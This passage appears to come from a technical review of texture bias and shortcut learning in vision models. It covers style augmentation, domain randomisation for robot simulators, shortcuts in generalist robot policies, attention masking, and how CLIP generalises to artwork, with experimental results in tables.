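| 16 styles per picture | 63.4 | 0.79 | 56.7 | 0.78 |

The CNN did better with 16 styles than with one, while the transformer did slightly worse. Extra styles also helped the CNN more on pictures with noise, blur, low contrast and similar damage. When trained on unaltered pictures, the CNN kept 27% of its normal score on these damaged ones. One style per picture hardly changed this, but 16 raised it to 54%. The transformer improved from 33% to 58% with four styles, and one style worked nearly as well.

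The advantage of several styles didn't carry over to PASCAL Context, a set of everyday indoor and outdoor photographs. There the CNN scored 39.9 with one style per picture and 36.1 with 16, compared with 52.3 for ordinary training. Using 16 styles also took about 4.1 seconds per image, against 0.16 for one. Mixing several styles seems worth trying for a CNN that labels street scenes, but there is little reason to make it the default.

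Full restyling hurt some classes far more than others. With 16 styles, the CNN's Cityscapes score for roads fell only from 98.0 to 96.8, but its score for motorcycles fell from 59.7 to 33.9. Hamscher and colleagues suggest that motorcycles are rare in the data and become harder to tell from bicycles once restyled. Eisenhardt and colleagues also warn that restyling can damage small objects and erase differences between classes that depend on texture.

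Restyling only half of the 16 cells brought the CNN back to 71.1 and kept part of the shift towards shape, with a score of 0.66. That is a reasonable compromise for general robustness, but it would be a poor one for the cat-and-dog collector, because many pictures would still contain unaltered pencil lines.

### How much of the training set to restyle

The best proportion of restyled images differed between experiments on new domains. Somavarapu and colleagues restyled each PACS image with a fixed probability. Average accuracy was 84.6% at a probability of 10%, 84.1% at 50%, 83.4% at 75% and 81.3% when they restyled every image. Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, took styles from other images in the training batch. Their AlexNet did best on PACS at 50% or 75%. They used 90% for a ResNet-18 on the same dataset, and only 10% on Office-Home,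 a collection of everyday objects in four domains.

Restyling a small proportion of the training images can be enough for a large gain in accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained a network on plain handwritten digits and tested it on four other digit datasets. Randomly recolouring 10% of the training images raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 69.2%, although recolouring 50% worked best.

Eisenhardt and colleagues drew 80% of their training images from the restyled set and 20% from the originals. They chose this ratio in preliminary experiments, and in print they compare it only with using restyled images alone. Adding the originals raised mIoU by 0.5 points with one restyled version per image and by 0.9 with several. This suggests that including some originals helps, but it doesn't show that 20% is the best share.

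These results offer little guidance on what proportion of pictures to restyle when the aim is to remove a shortcut. The benchmarks don't deliberately link style to class, so keeping some original pictures does little harm and preserves useful natural textures. In the cat-and-dog collection, untouched pictures would preserve the shortcut, so the collector should restyle every picture or keep originals only in a set balanced by animal and medium.

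Studies also differ in how strongly they restyle images. Jackson and colleagues got their best results on a small set of photographs at half strength (*α* = 0.5), while Cappio Borlino and colleagues usually did best at full strength. Umakantha and colleagues blended each restyled image with the original in roughly equal parts. When pencil lines are the shortcut, full strength is the safer starting point, because a drawing restyled at half strength still has visible pencil lines.

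### What ordinary augmentation already achieves

Simple changes to the images can reduce texture bias without style transfer. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a series of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, each with one more change than the last.

| Change added | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
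| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Standard training often uses only a small crop of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Requiring crops to cover at least 64% of the picture raised shape bias by more than 12 points.

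Colour distortion provided most of the improvement on sketches and did not reduce ImageNet accuracy. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points, but they slightly reduced accuracy on sketches and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points. Rising shape bias alone is therefore not a good reason to keep adding augmentation when the goal is better results on new styles.

Style transfer and random filters still improve accuracy more than colour changes alone. In Xu and colleagues' PACS experiment, an AlexNet's accuracy on sketches rose from 55.3% to 62.4% with colour distortion and to 69.7% with random filters. Somavarapu and colleagues' ResNet-18 rose from 65.7% to 71.9% with colour distortion, flips and crops, and to 78.9% when they added style transfer. In both cases, ordinary changes such as colour distortion achieved about half of the total gain. When Jackson and colleagues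 tested on office objects from an unfamiliar source, style augmentation beat colour distortion by three to four points.

Here too, a network trained on restyled images retained information about texture. Somavarapu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's features, and the classifier could identify the texture of cue-conflict images 99% of the time.

More specialised training methods may add little once the training images are restyled. Cappio Borlino and colleagues tested four, which use clustering, staged training, learned image changes or an extra task of recognising rotated pictures. On PACS, a ResNet-18 trained with only flips and crops scored 78.5%, and the specialised methods scored between 79.7% and 81.8%. Adding style transfer raised the ResNet-18 to 84.3% and the specialised methods to between 82.2% and 83.8%. The collector should therefore try style augmentation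 before a more complicated training method.

Style augmentation made almost no difference on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four datasets. The ordinary network scored 72.5% without it and 72.3% with it. The datasets differ mainly in camera, lighting and viewpoint, and giving one photograph the colours of another doesn't show the object from a new angle.

### A worked configuration

The collector can combine these results as follows. None of the experiments above tested this exact combination, so the settings are starting points.

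1. **Set aside real pictures** for the final test and for choosing settings, as described earlier.
2. **Train a comparison network** on the original 2,000 pictures with colour distortion and large crops.
3. **Balance the media.** Use a diffusion model to make one drawing and one photograph from every picture. Drawings need redrawing too, so that traces of editing don't reveal the original medium. After checking, this gives up to 4,000 pictures in four equal groups.
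4. **Add painting styles.** Restyle each of these pictures three times with AdaIN at full strength, choosing from 10,000 paintings without regard to the animal or medium. At 0.16 seconds each, 12,000 pictures take about half an hour.
5. **Mix the pictures.** Draw 80% of each training batch from the painted pictures and 20% from the balanced edits, and apply colour distortion to both. Leave out the original collection.

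If the network does well on edited pictures but poorly on real ones, the collector can replace some of the edits with a balanced set of real pictures. The original collection has at most 50 real pictures for each of the two rare groups, so the collector may need to find more.

Other mistakes produce different signs:

| Wrong choice | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Too few painting styles | Accuracy drops on test pictures restyled with paintings that training didn't use. |
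| Painting styles that depend on the animal | A classifier can predict the animal from the style paintings alone. |
| A method that leaves the old medium visible | A second network can tell which restyled pictures began as drawings. |
| Unbalanced originals in the mix | Changing the medium of an unpainted picture still shifts the log-odds of "cat", even if it has little effect on painted ones. |
| Restyling that is too strong | People can no longer recognise some of the animals. |
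| Mixing styles too late in the network | Accuracy on new styles falls below that of a network without mixing. |
| Style transfer where colour distortion would do | The comparison network does just as well on the flipped group and in the paired test. |

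## Randomising appearance in simulators and robot data

A simulator draws each picture from a description of a three-dimensional scene, so it can change the style by rendering the scene again. This avoids the traces of the old style that restyling a finished picture can leave, such as pencil outlines under the new paint. The program places the objects, which fixes the label, and then chooses colours, textures and lighting in separate random draws. This directly carries out the intervention that augmentation imitates, and it makes every property the program randomises independent of the label.

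Photographs rarely allow shape and surface appearance to vary separately. A photographed cat comes with its own fur, so someone collecting cat and dog images would need detailed 3D models of both animals to change one without the other. Domain randomisation is especially popular in robotics because engineers often work with blocks, cups and tables, which are much easier to model, and because real demonstrations take hours of work.

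### Finding an object without its colour

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. They used eight geometric objects, such as a cone and a cube, and trained a separate network to output the coordinates of each. For every training image, the simulator randomly chose:

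- the number of other objects on the table, from 0 to 10, and their shapes
- the position and texture of every object
- the textures of the table, floor, background and robot
- the camera's position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, its direction to within 0.1 radians (about 6°) and its field of view to within 5%
- the number of lights, their positions and directions, and how strongly they produced highlights
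- the type and amount of noise in the image.

Each texture was a single random colour, or a gradient or checkerboard of two random colours, and none had to look realistic.

Colour can't identify the target in these pictures because the simulator assigned every object's texture in the same way. If a cone stands among four other objects, a red object has the same one in five chance of being the cone as a blue one. Only size and shape distinguish the cone from the rest.

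On 480 real webcam images, the networks located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, at a distance of 70 to 105 cm. Their error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the gap between simulation and reality remained. The real-world figures come from the best of several training settings, which probably makes them slightly optimistic. The networks were still accurate enough for a robot to pick up the target in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes, including some with the target close to objects of the same colour.

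Tobin and colleagues then removed one kind of variation at a time. The table shows the average error in centimetres on real images after training on 20,000 simulated ones.

| Training | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects in training | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

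The last row probably reflects a shortcut that random textures can't remove. If the target is always alone on the table during training, a network can learn to output the position of whatever is there. That rule works with any texture and fails only when a second object appears.

With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped sharply when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000, so at this scale new textures helped more than new arrangements of objects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet became fairly accurate with 5,000 simulated images and improved up to about 50,000. With enough images, networks that started from random weights did nearly as well.

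### Comparing textures, lights and cameras

Tobin and colleagues showed that unrealistic textures can be enough, but they didn't compare them with realistic ones. Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) did so in *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*. They trained networks to locate a red, a green and a yellow cube from two camera views, and measured the error on 250 real scenes. The textures for the robot, table, walls and floor were either simple computer-generated patterns or 1,203 realistic, high-quality materials. The realistic materials worked much better, and Garcia and colleagues suggest this is because they vary in richer ways. The number of textures isn't all that matters, since a computer can generate any number of simple patterns.

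They tuned the range of each kind of variation separately and then combined them. Each row marked "plus" below adds one kind of variation to the row above. In the altered scenes, they changed the tablecloth, lighting, cube colours or camera position.

| Training images | Error in usual scene (cm) | Error in altered scenes (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated, nothing randomised | 7.55 | 8.22 |
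| plus realistic textures | 2.52 | 3.53 |
| plus lighting | 2.66 | 3.65 |
| plus object colours | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| plus camera | 1.33 | 2.70 |
| plus ordinary image augmentation | 0.95 | 1.97 |
| 100,000 simulated, everything randomised | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| 750 real | 0.72 | 3.08 |
| 100,000 simulated, then 750 real | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Varying textures helped by far the most, while random lighting didn't help. The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the variations were added, because later additions had less error left to remove. Ordinary image augmentation, which changed brightness, contrast and colour and shifted the picture by a few pixels, only reduced the error from 7.55 to 6.92 cm when used alone. It had achieved much more on sketches and cartoons. One likely reason is that it changes the whole picture in the same way, whereas a simulator can give the table one texture and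 the wall another.

Garcia and colleagues used the same settings to train robots for seven tasks, including stacking cubes, sweeping up foam pieces and straightening a rope. With image augmentation alone, the robots failed every real trial. Adding textures raised the average to 11.3 successes out of 20, lighting and object colours raised it to 14.0, and camera variation raised it to 18.6. The settings ranked in the same order as in the cube test, so a few hundred labelled pictures can replace many slow robot trials when choosing what to randomise.

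For stacking, they also compared a robot trained on 2,000 simulated demonstrations with one trained on 150 real demonstrations, which took about four and a half hours to collect. Both succeeded in all 20 trials in the usual scene. When a patterned cloth covered the table, the robot trained in simulation still succeeded in all 20 trials, while the one trained on real demonstrations succeeded only once.

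This may not be a shortcut, although it looks like one. If the table looked the same in every real demonstration, its appearance couldn't have helped to predict the robot's next movement. The robot may simply have had no training on patterned tables. The difference in the amount of data could also have contributed.

Further training on the 150 real demonstrations didn't undo the benefit of randomisation. The robot trained in simulation still succeeded on the patterned cloth in all 20 trials, whereas Shape-ResNet lost its shift towards shape after a final round of training on photographs. This may be because texture helps predict the label in ImageNet, but a table that always looks the same doesn't help predict what the robot should do.

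### The cost of randomising too widely

In the cube test, colour is part of the content because it identifies each cube, so Garcia and colleagues shifted the colours only slightly. On a hue scale from 0 to 1, pure red is at 0 and pure yellow is at about 0.17. Their best setting moved each hue by up to 0.05, which keeps red and yellow apart. With shifts of up to 0.1, an orange cube at 0.08 could have started as either red or yellow, so its colour would not determine the correct label. In their tests, large colour shifts increased the error considerably, as did too much variation in the camera.

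Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, studied the trade-off mathematically. They took a *policy* (the rule a robot uses to choose its actions) with the best average performance across a set of randomised simulators, and analysed how much less reward it would earn in the real world than the best policy for that world. The simulators differed in physical properties such as friction, not in appearance.

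Their guarantee requires one of the simulators to match the real world. When properties such as friction vary continuously, an exact match has zero probability, so a reasonable share of the random draws must be close to the real world. The robot must also be able to get from any situation to any other in a limited time, and the policy needs a memory. For example, a robot that remembers how far a box slid when pushed can work out how slippery the floor is and act accordingly.

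For *M* simulators and a task of *H* steps, the loss is at most of the order of

*D √( M³ H log(MH) )*,

where *D* is the longest time the robot should need to get from one situation to another. The loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. Doubling the number of simulators makes the limit nearly three times as large.

With continuous ranges, the main term is divided by the probability that a random simulator is close to the real one. If an engineer randomises three properties and makes each range twice as wide as necessary, the probability of being close on all three falls to an eighth of its value, which makes this term at least eight times as large. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

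In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analysed how to avoid very wide ranges by fitting the distribution of simulators to recordings from the real system. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the fitted distribution approaches the true physical properties as the recordings accumulate. This is useful for friction but could be harmful for appearance, because recordings from a single laboratory would narrow the random textures to that laboratory's table, and the robot might then fail on other tables.

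Friction also differs from wallpaper in that it changes what the robot should do. A policy for all levels of friction has to compromise between them or estimate the current level. The proof by Rabinovitz and colleagues implies that a network can ignore an irrelevant style without losing anything, so randomising an irrelevant property widely should matter mainly because it makes the task harder to learn.

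In *Attention from Action, for Action*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms either with the original tabletop or with the same movements rendered on 25 different tabletops, then tested them on new tabletops. With 100 demonstrations per task, complicated textures could make the relevant objects so hard to learn that the difficulty outweighed the benefit of variety. The varied tabletops consistently helped when there were 1,000 demonstrations.

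Random backgrounds can also be added to real footage. *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes filming robots in front of a green screen and using software to replace the screen with random textures. After training with a green cup, a robot did better on other kinds of object but slightly worse on cups, probably because the strong textures made shapes harder to recognise.

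### When the scene reveals the task

A *generalist robot policy* is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Such policies usually learn from recordings that many laboratories made separately. Each laboratory has its own tables, cameras and tasks, so a policy can use the look of the scene as a shortcut to identify the task.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the first image of each recording across 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million recordings. The images within each sub-dataset varied far less than those in collections such as ImageNet, and images from different sub-datasets formed clusters with little overlap. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

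Policies trained on this collection can ignore their instructions. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues told three of them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

To explain this, Xing and colleagues measured the link between the task *u* and an irrelevant property *v*, such as the camera's viewpoint, by

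*Ī = 2 I(u, v) ÷ ( H(u) + H(v) )*.

Here *I* is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other, and *H* is the entropy, or how many bits it takes on average to specify each. The score is 0 if there is no link and 1 if each determines the other. For two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks or viewpoints, they proved that

*Ī = 4 ÷ (C + 4)*,

where *C* adds up the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, *C* is 0 and the score is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the score falls to a third.

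Despite the lower score, the viewpoint still gives exactly one bit about the task, because it always identifies which sub-dataset the recording came from. But the sub-dataset no longer determines the task, so the policy has to use the instruction or the objects to choose among the remaining four tasks.

They also argue that overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the link, and that it disappears when both contain the same tasks and viewpoints. But it disappears only if either the tasks or the viewpoints also occur in the same proportions in both. Suppose two laboratories make the same number of recordings, and both use cameras A and B for tasks A and B. The first uses camera A in 95% of its recordings and, independently, performs task A in 95%, while the second does each in only 5%. Every combination of camera and task occurs in both laboratories, but 90.5% of all recordings from camera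 A show task A.

Xing and colleagues tested their explanation on a simulated arm that puts a bowl on a plate. The training data had two parts, each with its own range of camera viewpoints and its own starting positions for the bowl, and the test swapped these pairings. When the viewpoint ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded. When the ranges were wider or closer together, the policies sometimes succeeded. This held for all three policies, including π₀, which was pretrained on large robot datasets. The policies stopped attempting the wrong task before they could complete the right one, so a success rate alone would not have shown the first stage of the improvement.

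Adding viewpoints can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own set, one policy's success on the swapped combinations fell to zero. Giving cats and dogs separate sets of painting styles creates the same problem.

### Repairing the link on a real robot

In a test on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of one instruction using only a left-hand camera and 20 of another using only a right-hand camera. They fine-tuned π₀ on these demonstrations and then swapped the cameras. People watched videos of the trials and gave a score of 1 if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed or hesitant, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

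| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Both changes clearly helped, but with only ten trials per condition, the difference between 75% and 55% could be due to chance.

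The demonstrations with the third object worked even though each of the two original tasks still appeared from only one camera. Each camera now showed two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose between them, and it seems to have kept doing so when the cameras were swapped. A policy can apparently abandon a shortcut while some of the correlation remains. Xing and colleagues don't report a control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original tasks, so part of the improvement may come from having more data.

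In another experiment, the robot learned to move a banana on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon on a bare table, again with a different camera for each. Software cut out the fruit, filled in the background, pasted the other fruit in its place and put the original elsewhere as a distraction. This breaks the link between fruit and scene by changing the content and keeping the scene, the reverse of style augmentation. The average shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. Xing and colleagues measured only the shortcut score here, not whether the robot completed the task. They also haven't tried these repairs on the full Open X-Embodiment collection.

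### Masking irrelevant regions

Engineers can train the policy to ignore irrelevant parts of the picture instead of randomising them. This requires no extra textures, but a person or another network has to determine which parts are irrelevant.

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network on human annotations to produce a mask marking the robot and the objects that matter for a task. While fine-tuning a policy, they added a penalty for differences between this mask and the policy's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each image patch contributes. The penalty conflicted with the main training objective in more than half of the 20,000 steps, so they removed the conflicting part of each update. The trained policy uses ordinary images without a mask.

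They tested a policy called π₀.₅ in simulation with several unrelated objects scattered on the table. The average success rate over eight tasks rose from 41% with ordinary fine-tuning to 71% with the penalty. On five real tasks with new distractions, such as socks or spare furniture parts, the success rate rose from 27% to 53%. Performance also improved slightly without the distractions.

These results show that the method makes policies more robust, but they are weaker evidence about shortcuts. The new objects had never been linked to any action, so they may have disrupted the policy only because they were unfamiliar. The main experiments also compare masking only with ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether adding random objects and textures to the training scenes would have worked as well.

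Zhuang and colleagues found the relevant regions without human annotation, by training a network to predict the robot's next movement and recording which patches of the image it used. They cropped the image to those regions and blended random textures into the rest, combining masking with randomisation. The original image kept up to 80% of its weight in the relevant regions and at least 30% elsewhere, in case the mask was wrong. On three real tasks with changed lighting or backgrounds, the robot succeeded in 60.0% of trials, compared with 20.0% for the best alternative they tested. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of cropping from that of the random textures.

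A region learned this way may contain a shortcut. If a yellow tablecloth always accompanies the banana, the cloth helps predict the robot's movement, so the network could mark it as important. Human annotators can avoid that mistake if they know what the task requires. *Mask World Model* (2026) describes another variant, in which a policy learns to predict how masks of the scene will change and then works from ordinary images.

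Hiding an entire camera view can also help. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MaskVLA*, fine-tuned policies on 50 demonstrations per task in clean simulated scenes and tested them with random textures, lighting and clutter. Average success fell from 62.8% in clean scenes to zero for one policy, and from 77.3% to 36.0% for π₀. For a policy that relied heavily on its overhead camera, they then randomly blanked out that view in a small share of training steps, which forced the policy to use the robot's wrist cameras. Success in the randomised scenes rose from 55% to 75%, although three quarters of that gain came from a single task, stacking bowls.

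Masks don't help when the misleading cue is on the object itself. If every mug in the demonstrations is red, a perfect mask removes the table and the wall but keeps the red. The engineer would still have to recolour the mugs or record demonstrations with mugs of other colours.

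## Collecting real images in many styles

The web contains cats as photographs, cartoons, woodcuts and tattoos, so a model trained on enough web pictures might get varied styles without any restyling or rendering. Real pictures also lack the traces that editing leaves. But nobody assigns their styles at random, so any link between style and label depends on what people draw, photograph and post.

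### CLIP and its accuracy on artwork

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It learns from web images and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second network turns a caption into a list of the same length. Within each training batch, if *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, training minimises

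*−log [ exp(s<sub>ii</sub> / τ) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>ij</sub> / τ) ]*,

where *τ* is a scaling factor. This is small when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. A matching term does the same for each caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

Models of this kind do very well on artwork. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), SigLIP-2, a later model that works on the same principle, scores 96.1% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and 76.2% on sketches of ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet photographs gets well under half of ImageNet-R right. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size and amount of training data.

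High scores on drawings are evidence of generalisation to new styles only if the training data contained no drawings. A model with high scores could also still favour some labels over others because an image is drawn in pencil. CLIP's training rewards it for encoding style, since many captions mention it, as in "a pencil drawing of a cat".

### Controlling the styles in the training data

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on image collections whose styles they controlled. They started with roughly half a million captioned photographs from ImageNet and added pictures from DomainNet, which covers 345 object classes in six domains: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraws (very simple doodles).

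They chose 15 classes, including lions, pizzas and tractors, and always tested the models on pictures of those classes in one style. The models could answer with any of the 345 classes, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. Every training set contained photographs of all the classes, and the sets were about the same size. The table shows accuracy on the 15 classes, averaged over three training runs.

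| Added to the photographs | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraws | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Every style except the test style | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| The test style, without the 15 classes | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Every style, but no test-style pictures of the 15 classes | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
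| Every style and every class | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points and on clip art by seven, although the models had never trained on the style they were tested on. Kempf and colleagues therefore call domain diversity a prerequisite for generalisation to new styles and to new combinations of class and style. "Prerequisite" is too strong for paintings, because training on photographs alone worked just as well for them, perhaps because paintings contain about as much detail as photographs.

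The choice of styles also mattered. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most on sketches, while infographics and quickdraws helped little or did slight harm. Adding sketches helped most on clip art. A model that will have to recognize objects in embroidery would probably gain more from training on one similar style, such as cross-stitch patterns, than on several unrelated ones.

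The benefit doesn't require captions, since ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures improved from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches. But variety did not fully replace pictures of the right class in the right style. The best mixture without sketches of the 15 classes was still 14 points behind the one that included them.

### When some sketches are worse than none

Kempf and colleagues test whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and on sketches of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog. Adding sketches of 330 classes to training data in the other styles lowered accuracy on sketches of the remaining 15 classes from 30.1% to 28.1%. When the training data otherwise contained only photographs, adding clip art of the 330 classes lowered accuracy on clip art from 20.3% to 17.1%. These drops are small, and some are within the variation between runs, but one would expect the added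 images to help, so the lack of improvement still needs explaining.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were learning a shortcut. No training sketch shows a lion, so a model can learn that sketches never show lions. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects outside the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when sketches were the only added style, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when the other styles were present too. So a model does learn something useful about sketches in general, but a bias towards the classes it had seen sketched had cancelled the benefit. Ordinary classifiers showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 27.4% without sketches, 22.2% with sketches of the 330 classes, and 30.1% with sketches of other objects.

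Style and label are not independent here. Lions appear in the training images but in none of the sketches, so *p(lion | sketch)* is zero while *p(lion)* is not. Replacing the sketches didn't correct this, because there were still no sketched lions. It only meant that the labels the shortcut favoured were no longer possible answers. The cat-and-dog collector can't remove labels this way, because the classifier must choose between "cat" and "dog".

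Only a few missing combinations of class and style are enough to cause this problem. DomainNet has 2,070 combinations (345 classes × 6 styles), and the most varied of these training sets lacked only 15. When Kempf and colleagues gradually added the missing pictures, accuracy on most styles rose roughly in proportion to the number added, so a handful of examples per class closed only a little of the accuracy gap.

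Large web collections may already fill some of the gaps. When the base dataset was CC12M, a collection of about ten million captioned web images, adding sketches of the 330 classes to the other styles no longer lowered accuracy (51.7%, compared with 51.2% without them). Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches already in CC12M. However, when sketches of the 330 classes were the only addition, accuracy on the other 15 classes fell from 48.3% to 41.7%. A model trained on a varied web collection can therefore still learn a shortcut if the training data also includes a large, incomplete set in one style.

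### Separate processing for separate styles

Quickdraws were the clearest failure. A model trained on every style recognised 50.7% of quickdraws from the classes it had seen as quickdraws, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes it had not. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the cause, because half of them named the style. With neutral captions, the model's final representations of quickdraws became much more similar to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the 15 classes was only 0.7%.

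They then looked at earlier stages of the network. For each class in each style, they identified the 10% of neurons in each layer that most affected the answer and traced the three strongest inputs to each. This gives a *circuit*, a map of the parts of the network that contribute most to the answer. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, circuits for quickdraws scored 0.218 against those for the other styles, while the other styles averaged 0.268. The network seems to process quickdraws partly separately from other styles, so what it has learned about lions from photographs is of little use for recognizing a doodled lion.

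Generalisation worked better for clip art and sketches, and for these, training on more styles increased the overlap between the most important features of different styles by about seven and four percentage points respectively. These results fit the explanation, but they are correlations and depend heavily on doodles, an unusual style with so little detail that this alone might explain both the separate circuits and the low accuracy. A stronger test would force a network to share circuits across styles and measure whether accuracy improves.

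Using the same detector for every medium and keeping the medium from affecting the score solve different problems. Even with a perfectly balanced collection, a network could learn separate detectors for drawn and photographed cats, and both might fail on embroidery. Another network could use one cat detector for every medium and still lower the "cat" score whenever it detected a photograph.

### Removing drawings from web data

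*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on artwork because it trained on near-copies of the test images. After the researchers removed the most similar images from LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images, accuracy fell by only 11% of its previous value on ImageNet-Sketch and 6% on ImageNet-R. CLIP therefore seemed to generalise well beyond its training data.

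But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* found that at least 11 million renditions remained in that reduced collection. Its researchers instead tried to remove the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, and kept only the images that the classifiers could sort with about 98% precision. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models on different collections of about 57 million images each and tested the models on sets with images of the wrong type removed.

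| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 28% of the natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point and more than doubled accuracy on renditions. Adding more natural images didn't make up for missing renditions. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained without renditions reached only about 40% of the ordinary model's accuracy on most rendition tests.

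Kempf and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. Removing near-copies leaves plenty of other sketches in the training data, so the model can still combine what it learns about sketches with what it learns about each object. Removing all renditions takes away what it would learn about sketches. Together, the experiments make it likely that CLIP handles drawings well mainly because it was trained on them. They don't test whether it treats a drawing as evidence for particular labels.

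### Spurious cues that remain in web-trained models

The best evidence that web-trained models use shortcuts comes from testing them on photographs with different backgrounds. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which one CLIP model was most accurate into an easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate into a hard group. They kept only animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between the groups. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

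The gap also appeared in models that played no part in choosing the photographs. All the networks below are vision transformers.

| Network | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, medium | 400 million web images | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, medium | 2 billion web images | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, medium | 2 billion filtered web images | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
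| CLIP, large | 2 billion web images | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Ordinary classifier, medium | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Using five times as much web data made almost no difference, while careful filtering and a larger network both helped. More data from the same sources can just add more photos of polar bears on snow. The ordinary classifier had a smaller drop than any of these CLIP models, but the comparison is biased against CLIP because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose animals and backgrounds that had caused trouble for a CLIP model.

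In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) dispute that backgrounds explain the whole gap. They hid groups of similar image patches from a CLIP model to measure how much each group contributed to its answer, then checked whether the important patches lay on the animal or behind it. The background accounted for 6.2% of the errors on the easy images and 7.3% on the hard ones. Most errors were confusions between similar species, such as jaguars and cheetahs. But this method could miss a background that contributes little yet still decides the model's choice between two similar animals.

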